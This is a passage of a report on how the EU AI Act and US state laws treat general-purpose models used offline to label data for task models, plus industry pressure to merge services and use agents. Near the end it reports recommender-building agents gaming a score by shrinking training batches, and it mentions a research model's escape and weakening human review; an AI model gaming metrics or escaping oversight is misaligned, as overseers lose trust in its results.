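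The marketplace's filter is therefore an AI system but not a general-purpose one, because it does only one job. The model that labelled its training examples is a general-purpose model whatever the marketplace used it for. According to recital 97, which law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* reproduces, a model isn't a system on its own and needs further parts, such as a user interface. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts to interpret its binding articles.)

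Under the Act, a company that develops a model or system and releases it under its own name is a *provider*, and a company that uses a system in its work is a *deployer*. A company that builds a system for its own use is also a provider, so the marketplace is both the provider and the deployer of its filter.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Providers must document the model for regulators, give technical information to companies that plan to build it into their systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. All these duties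 apply whether a particular customer wants labels or a chatbot.

The duties for general models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the stricter rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. At the end of 2026, developers of general models therefore have duties in force, while builders of high-risk task models are mostly still preparing for theirs.

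### Which models count as general-purpose

The definition leaves "significant generality" open, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For many language models, developers can estimate the operations as

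*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens used in training.

The test has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations passes both parts, but the Commission doesn't count it as a general model because transcription is all it does well. A chess program trained with as much computation doesn't count either. Drexler takes a similar view of translation, giving more weight to the range of work a system can do than to the amount of training.

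By the same formula, training the marketplace's filter would take about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations if it has 110 million parameters and sees 10 million listings of 100 tokens each. That is roughly 1/150,000 of the threshold. Even with BERT's original training included, the total would be less than a thousandth of the threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers checking whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk must also include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. But they needn't include the computation used to train a parent model that they distilled into the new one. If a labeller with 100 billion parameters processed all the listings, it would use about 2 × 10²⁰ operations (running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it). That computation might count towards the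 filter's total, if labels are synthetic data, but the far larger amount used to train the labeller would not.

A company that adapts someone else's general model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines include an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters that was trained on 18 trillion tokens. To exceed the threshold, a company would have to retrain all of that model on about 6 trillion more tokens. A marketplace that turned a small language model into a filter would use far less computation than that.

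### Models that output only vectors

An encoder that only produces embeddings fails the second part of the Commission's test, because a list of 768 numbers isn't language, an image or a video. The Commission explains that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. On this reading, variant B's encoder is probably not a general-purpose model, however much computation was used to train it.

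There is a fair argument that text encoders can count as general-purpose AI models. Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as showing significant generality, and it doesn't mention the form of their output. Many text encoders fit that description. Engineers can also train heads for many tasks on the same embeddings, which looks like the "variety of downstream systems" in the definition. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test can still count if it is exceptionally general, so a very capable encoder may not be exempt.

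The encoder's legal treatment may also depend on how it was made and by whom. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer turned its own language model into an encoder, its duties for the language model would therefore arguably cover the encoder too. Another company that did the same work with little computation would probably have no duties as a model provider.

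As a result, the supplier of the marketplace's hard labels has duties because the labelling model can generate text. The supplier of its embeddings may have none, which is odd because embeddings are far more informative than hard labels.

### A general model used only inside one company

Most marketplaces would rent or download a general model that is already on the market, so its developer's duties would apply anyway. The harder case is a company that builds a general model and uses it only for its own overnight runs. Recital 97 of the AI Act says the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes that are not essential" for providing a product or service to others, if the rights of natural persons are not affected. The recital does not extend this exemption to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists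 the absence of systemic risk as a third condition.

The nightly run in variant B seems essential to the service, because new listings never reach the ranking without fresh embeddings. The weekend labelling run in variant A sounds like an internal process and is less clearly essential, because the filter keeps working without the general model. But the filter can take down a sole trader's lawful listings and cut off their income, so the company would have trouble showing that nobody's rights are affected.

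The company could instead argue that it never placed the general model on the market. Under Recital 97, a provider places its model on the market when it integrates the model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that only wrote labels is not integrated into the filter. If integration were the only trigger, offline use would keep the general model outside the rules, and the company would not need the exemption.

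The Commission's FAQ is broader, and counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service or that affect people's rights. The FAQ lists this separately from integration. That reading seems closer to the recital's purpose, since otherwise a company could avoid the duties by saving its model's outputs before using them. But neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, so offline use could still affect whether the duties apply.

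### The marketplace's duties

When the marketplace rents its labeller, the general model's developer has the ordinary duties for models and the marketplace has very few. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not sorting advertisements. The marketplace must take measures to help its staff understand AI, a duty that the 2026 amendments softened. Consumer protection and online platform laws probably matter more to a seller whose listing has disappeared.

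A very large marketplace would also have a different supervisor. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over AI systems built into platforms that the EU has designated as very large. The office also supervises systems "based on" a general-purpose model if the same company or group of companies made both. A ranker that reads a general model's vectors on every request might be based on that model, but this is harder to say of a filter that only learned from the model's labels.

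The marketplace may have a weaker claim to information about the general model if it only uses the model offline. The developer must share documentation with companies that intend to integrate the model, and a company that only wants labels doesn't integrate it. The developer will probably give all its customers the same documents, but the marketplace might need to put this in its contract.

The amendments help companies find and correct harmful bias, one danger of nightly refreshes. Companies may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. The new rule extends to other systems, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as when a filter's decisions shape its next batch of training data. The marketplace could use the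 rule to check whether its labels disadvantage an ethnic group, provided that other data would not be enough and it deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

### A credit score learned from a general model

Suppose a lender has 200,000 old loan applications but few records of who repaid. The lender uses a general model to read each file and label the applicant a good or bad risk, then trains a small model to reproduce the labels. The small model then scores new applicants without using the general model.

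This scoring model is about as narrow as the marketplace's filter, but assessing people's creditworthiness is listed in Annex III. From December 2027 its provider must manage risks, document the system, keep records of its operation, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy standards. These duties follow from the score's purpose, and offline labelling doesn't remove any of them.

The Act's rules on data for high-risk systems require providers to manage annotation and labelling, among other operations, and to check training data for bias. The technical documentation must cover labelling procedures and the use of outside tools. These rules still apply when a lender has a general model, rather than clerks, write the labels. If the model marks down applicants for how they write, the lender has to look for that bias and correct it.

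The general model's supplier may also have a duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies models, services or processes "used or integrated" in it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty probably covers a labelling service, even though such a service is not obviously part of the finished system, because recital 88 (in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*) mentions processes that providers incorporate for training and retraining. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a European think tank on regulation, likewise notes that these rules extend to suppliers of inputs.

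Suppliers who give tools away under an open licence do not need this written agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. If the rule is read literally, a developer that published its weights would need an agreement with every lender that downloaded them and used them in this way, which seems unworkable. The 2026 amendments also introduced fines for breaching this duty, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for most breaches by operators at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

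The lender could instead skip the small model, have the general model score every current customer overnight, and look up the stored score when someone asks for a loan. No live call takes place, but the general model is now assessing real people's credit. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This applies to the lender even though it stores the scores before using them. The system's original provider must then help with information and access, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses.

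| | Marketplace's filter | Lender's scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Duties for models | Duties for models, and probably a written agreement with the lender |
| Company that builds the task model | Few duties under the Act | Full duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Company that uses it | Few duties under the Act | Human oversight, a rights assessment before first use, and explanations to applicants |
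| Effect of labelling offline | May weaken the claim to documentation | Leaves the high-risk duties in place |

An applicant who is refused a loan can ask for an explanation of how the score affected the decision. The lender could answer that frequent changes of address lowered the score. But the lender may not know why frequent moves matter, because that depends on the labels, which a general model wrote.

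A lender can keep making monthly refreshes without a new assessment if it describes them in the original one. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This works while the labeller stays the same, but replacing it with another model could change what "good risk" means even if the scoring program's code doesn't change.

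### Medical devices

Medical devices are a useful comparison because regulators have long approved them product by product. In the EU, independent testing organisations called *notified bodies* assess the riskier ones. From August 2028, that assessment will include the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

A program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might be trained on labels that a general model extracted from old radiology reports. The notified body assesses the program and does not separately approve the general model. But it can ask for the training and test data, demand more evidence or carry out its own tests, and, as a last resort, obtain access to the device's trained model. It therefore considers the general model as part of how the device was developed. If the general model's labels confuse a collapsed lung with the chest tube used to treat one, the assessors can discover this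 by comparing the program's answers with those of doctors.

The 2026 amendments also use codes to classify notified bodies by the technology they are competent to assess. One code covers machine learning on images and video, in a group that excludes general-purpose AI. Another covers generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models. The X-ray program seems to belong under the first code, because it learned from the general model's labels but contains no part of the model. A program that read a general model's embeddings of each new X-ray would be more likely to fall under the second. The regulation doesn't define "based on", so a manufacturer could have to argue about the same boundary between variants A and B.

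### American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also put their main duties on large developers of frontier models.

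A developer's duties under these laws don't depend on how customers use the model. A developer whose model only labelled listings would have the same duties as one whose model ran a chatbot. The marketplace would have no duties under these laws unless it trained such a model itself. Its filter would be subject only to other laws, such as those on consumer protection or discrimination.

SB 53 also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including unreleased ones like the research model mainly responsible for OpenAI's escape in July 2026. The EU's position on such a model is less clear. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission considers that a model's life and the duty to manage systemic risk both begin with the first large training run. Someone worried that risk has shifted from deployed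 systems to earlier stages of development would find California's approach a better fit here, although it doesn't protect a seller or a borrower.

### Legal categories and bounded services

The EU's separation of duties seems workable so far. Regulators can supervise a general model without knowing every filter it helped to train, and they can judge a credit score without first deciding whether the general model is dangerous. But only the duties for general models have been in force for long. CERRE warns that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles allow. This problem will probably appear first in the rules on written agreements.

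The Act classifies a model as general-purpose by what it can do, whereas Drexler classifies a service by the task it performs and the limits it works within. A general model that translates letters under a fixed instruction is therefore a bounded service in his sense but still a general-purpose model in law.

A system can be high-risk and still be bounded. The lender's scoring model and the marketplace's filter can have the same architecture, the same two possible outputs and the same kind of training, yet only the lender's model is high-risk, because a refused loan can do more harm than a missing advertisement. A service that wrote ten-year plans for companies might fall outside the high-risk list, although its output would be far less bounded than a credit score.

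## Whether offline use stays offline under commercial pressure

None of these laws requires a company to keep a general model offline. The marketplace could use a general model offline to label its listings this year, then call one on every request next year. Sellers could then reach the general model directly, and offline use would no longer protect against its misuse through the product.

A company can also keep the general model out of the serving path but give it more of the development work, such as designing the ranker, testing it and choosing which version to release. Delays and costs discourage companies from calling the model for each live request, but they hardly discourage using it for development.

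### Pressure to merge services and remove people

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) described a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The marketplace's filter is weak and fairly safe, so its owner's concern is competition.

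Ngo expected services that need similar abilities to merge, because one system would be more efficient than several that each acquire those abilities separately. Barnett's arithmetic about general models supports this. A merged system could also take on new tasks without retraining. If the marketplace bans a type of knife, engineers with a live general model can add a sentence to its instructions, while engineers with a filter have to relabel listings, retrain the filter and test it.

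Ngo also doubted that complex tasks divide neatly into parts, and gave writing the critique as an example, since it required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. This objection hardly affects a filter, because sorting listings is already a separate job. It is a stronger objection to a shopping assistant that must work out what a buyer wants over a long conversation.

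Specialised models can compete well with general models on routine work. *LORE* (2025) compares models that judge whether a product matches a shopper's search. On ordinary cases, a model fine-tuned on labels alone was right 92.9 per cent of the time, against 84.5 per cent for GPT-5, which had only written instructions. On hard cases, the fine-tuned model scored 67.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 68.1 per cent. Also training a specialised model to reason raised its score on the hard cases to 71.5 per cent. General models have improved since GPT-5, so a company repeating the test now might find a smaller advantage for specialised models, or none on the hard cases.

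Ngo also described pressure to remove people from decision-making. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The separate systems might then merge into one, with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Shah replied that a person can check an AI adviser's plans without slowing the work much, just as a driver can follow Google Maps but avoid a closed road. Ngo thought such a person would have about as much control as a board of directors.

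### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that systems which only supply information will lose to systems that act, partly for economic reasons. People use Google Maps because they want to arrive somewhere, so a car that drives them there is worth more than good directions. YouTube replaced a model that predicted the next video with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. In a talk that Gwern cites, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

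People who check results also slow things down. If checking takes a share *h* of the total time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*]

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Suppose the marketplace's nightly refresh takes six hours of computing and two hours of review. However fast the computers get, the refresh can become at most four times faster unless the company shortens the review. Review before each refresh is one of the conditions for offline use, so this is pressure on the boundary even if no live call ever takes place.

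Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to work on each and how to design its own network. Choosing examples helps, for instance, in finding the point on a line where the correct label changes from "allowed" to "prohibited". Locating that point to within a fraction *ε* of the line's length takes on the order of 1/*ε* random examples, but only about log₂(1/*ε*) well-chosen ones. For a precision of 1 per cent, that is roughly 100 examples compared with seven.

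Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can behave like a tool by only answering. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also concerns the best possible performance, regardless of cost. A marketplace that answers a billion requests a month may prefer a slightly worse system that costs far less to run.

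In the discussion of his summary, Shah replied that separate services can make the improvements an agent would make to itself. One service could choose training examples and another could redesign the network, so the ranker would improve without becoming an agent. Overall, though, Shah agreed with Gwern rather than Drexler, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

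### What a live call costs

Suppose every call to a general model costs the same. Labelling 10 million listings once takes 10 million calls, while calling the model on each of a billion monthly requests takes a billion calls every month. The live system therefore costs 100 times as much in its first month and 1,200 times as much over a year. If the model has to score 20 listings separately for each request, the first-month ratio rises to 2,000.

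A fall in prices doesn't change these ratios, but it can change the decision. Let *v* be what the marketplace earns per request and *g* the extra fraction it would earn with a live model instead of an offline one. A live call pays for itself when

*c* < *gv*

Suppose the marketplace earns 5 cents a request and a live model would raise that by 1 per cent, or 0.05 cents. The wildlife researchers estimated that GPT-4, an older model, cost about two cents per call. At that price, live calls would cost about $21 million a month and bring in an extra $500,000. At a hundredth of that price, they would cost about $212,500 and bring in the same amount, so the company would have a good reason to switch.

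The comparison is different for the filter because it processes each listing once, rather than once per buyer. If sellers post a million new listings a month, a live general model would need only a million calls a month, a tenth of the number in the original labelling job. Sellers can also wait a few seconds for a decision. On cost and speed alone, variant A is therefore easier to move online than variant B, even though variant A is the clearer example of offline use.

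Existing technology can also handle a billion requests a month. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that Alibaba's system for running language models across its shopping, logistics and other businesses processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. At 1,000 tokens a request, the marketplace would need a trillion tokens a month, less than 1 per cent of what Alibaba processes in a day.

### Speed, repeatability and audit

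Response time is a stricter limit than cost for some products. The Disney+ homepage ranker described in *DRanker* (2026) handles tens of thousands of requests a second, each with thousands of candidates, and takes less than 25 milliseconds. In *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), a student model with 0.1 billion parameters serves the Chinese app's users, and 95 per cent of its responses take about 20 milliseconds or less. *K-CARE* (2026), at the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses almost exactly the arrangement in variant A. A model with 8 billion parameters labels the data, and a compact BERT model trained on those labels answers searches about ten times faster.

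Companies also cut costs when they use models offline. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes a model that grades search results for experiments, with no user waiting. A model with 8 billion parameters was slightly more accurate than a much smaller one, but it took six times as long and cost six times as much, so Pinterest chose the smaller model.

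A fixed task model is also easier to test and reproduce. Disney+ records the code behind each version of its ranker and tests each new version before release on invented viewers of different ages, tastes and regions. A company that rents a live general model can ask for a dated version, but the supplier may eventually withdraw it. Even a fixed version may answer differently on another run, as Ghita and colleagues found with their teacher model.

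These advantages matter most when somebody asks why the system made a decision. They are harder to see in sales figures than a rise in clicks, so a company may give them up more easily than it would give up speed.

### What companies have reported

Some companies keep the language model entirely offline. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple used one to label millions of pairs of searches and apps. Apple added the labels to the training data for the App Store's usual ranker, which still handles every search. The labeller was itself fairly specialised, a model with 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on human judgements. It reached an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.38 for an untuned model ten times its size. The new ranker helped most with rare searches, where Apple has few clicks to learn from.

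Kuaishou gives its offline models a larger role in advertising. *From Understanding to Action* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents infer what a user is trying to do and propose rules for what to recommend. The system keeps a rule only if it brings the prediction closer to something the user chose. A light model learns from the results and makes the live recommendations. No general model runs when a user is served, but users' behaviour already helps to select what the general model passes on to the light one.

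The search system in *LORE* stores the large model's judgements for common pairs of searches and products, which make up about 30 per cent of traffic, and trains smaller models to handle other pairs. The stored judgements raised the company's measure of good results by 4.8 per cent, and the smaller models raised it by 9.5 per cent. The company expected running the large model live to add only another 0.9 per cent, but had not yet tested that estimate on users. On these figures, offline use already provided most of the benefit.

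Other companies have moved a general model into the serving path. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) describes adding a language model to the home-finding chat assistant of QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing site. The model scores each candidate home against the user's request, and the assistant shows the best five. In a month-long experiment, clicks rose by 5.3 per cent and scheduled visits by 4.8 per cent. Responses took 4.2 seconds longer, which was acceptable in a chat but would be too slow for a scrolling feed. The cost of running models rose by only about 7 per cent, probably because the assistant was already making several language-model calls. Adding another call is fairly cheap once a general model is in the serving path.

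*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok reduced the cost of moderating videos with a large model. A small router compares new videos with known violations and passes on only the most suspicious 2.5 per cent. The large model, which is fine-tuned and understands both images and text, then gives a one-word verdict. This took 1.5 per cent of the computation needed to run the large model on every video, and automatic moderation actions rose by 41 per cent. Because the large model takes instructions in words, engineers can also adapt it to new moderation tasks without retraining, which supports Ngo's point about merging. If the marketplace sent 2.5 per cent of its billion monthly requests to a general model, it would make 25 million calls a month. That is only two and a half times the original labelling job, so routing removes much of the cost barrier that seemed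 to keep general models offline.

Google researchers expanded the general model's offline role in *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026). Language-model agents redesigned the model that finds candidates for a recommender, but the redesigned model alone found candidates for users.

| System | Where the general model runs | What serves users | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store search (Christakopoulou and colleagues) | Offline, writing labels | The usual ranker | Searches leading to a download up 0.24 per cent |
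| Kuaishou advertising (Chen and colleagues) | Offline, proposing and testing rules | A light recommender | Revenue up 4.5 per cent |
| Shopping search (*LORE*) | Offline, with live use planned | Stored judgements and smaller models | Good results up 4.8 and 9.5 per cent |
| QuintoAndar housing (Ntimane and Cunha) | Live | The general model, after an ordinary search | Clicks up 5.3 per cent |
| TikTok moderation (Wang and colleagues) | Live, for 2.5 per cent of videos | A router and the general model | Automatic actions up 41 per cent |
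| Google recommendations (Pan and colleagues) | Upstream, redesigning the task model | The redesigned model | User satisfaction up 3.77 per cent |

Companies seldom publish papers about failed launches. Each result compares a new system with the company's previous one on a measure the company picked, so the larger gains at QuintoAndar don't show that live models beat offline ones. None of the six papers compares the same general model live and offline on the same traffic. The papers also describe systems at one moment, whereas Ngo and Gwern made claims about change over time. Testing those claims would require following a fixed group of companies for several years and counting how many moved a general model into the serving path and how many moved one out.

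Other systems, like Autodesk's recommender, fall between live and offline. On the homepage of the shopping site Taobao, *MetaStrategy* (2026) runs a small language model outside the request path. The model writes a new ranking strategy when a user's situation has changed enough, and the live request only looks up the latest strategy.

A live model can also have narrow outputs, like the one that scores LinkedIn's search results. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) ranks job candidates with either an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model or a model rented from OpenAI. The model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₅ for the grades 1 to 5, and the software turns them into a score:

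*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

TikTok's moderation model returns only a verdict. If companies move general models online with outputs this limited, they lose some of the benefits of offline use without giving users an open-ended assistant.

### Agents that rebuild the task model

Gwern predicted a service in which customers upload data and a measure of cost, and a large network designs the best model for them. Companies now do something similar for their own rankers, and it is far more economical than making live calls. Wang and colleagues put the language-model bill for YouTube's self-evolving recommender at about $20,000 over six months, excluding the cost of training the models it tested. At the wildlife project's price for GPT-4, $20,000 would buy about 940,000 calls, or about 40 minutes of the marketplace's traffic. YouTube's agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week,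 compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand.

Google's RecEvolve completed 41 experiments in about two days. Its best design raised the main ranking score by about 20 per cent in offline tests before it went to live users. The largest improvement came when an agent gave more weight in training to videos that people watched for longer. As at YouTube, part of the gain came from changing what the model was trained to favour.

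In a separate session, the agents found a way to raise the score without improving the model. During training, the model had to pick out the right item from the others in the same batch. The agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, which made the test easier because the model had roughly an eighth as many wrong items to reject. An automatic check of the score alone would have accepted the change, but Pan and colleagues report that people noticed and reversed it.

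These systems support Shah's reply to Gwern, because the ranker gets many of the benefits of agency while remaining a bounded task model. But they also support Gwern's position, because the companies use agents to get those benefits.

The remaining safeguard is human review, and companies differ in how much of it they keep. Meta's *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stops after each stage of its work so that an engineer can approve, change or end it. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes a system that can work for weeks within a plan and computing budget that an engineer has approved. It adjusts the plan itself when something fails, but people still make the final decisions.

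With REA, three engineers prepared proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. Each engineer is now responsible for more than five times as many models. This may be fine if the agent does the routine work and leaves people time to review. Gao and colleagues found that reviewers accepted the agent's proposals much more often than those from the earlier process, and they credited better statistics and clearer records of failed ideas. But Gwern warns that people check a system less as they come to trust it, and a higher acceptance rate alone can't show whether that has happened. Meta could find out by occasionally including a proposal with a known flaw, such as a smaller batch that makes the test easier, and counting how often reviewers catch it.
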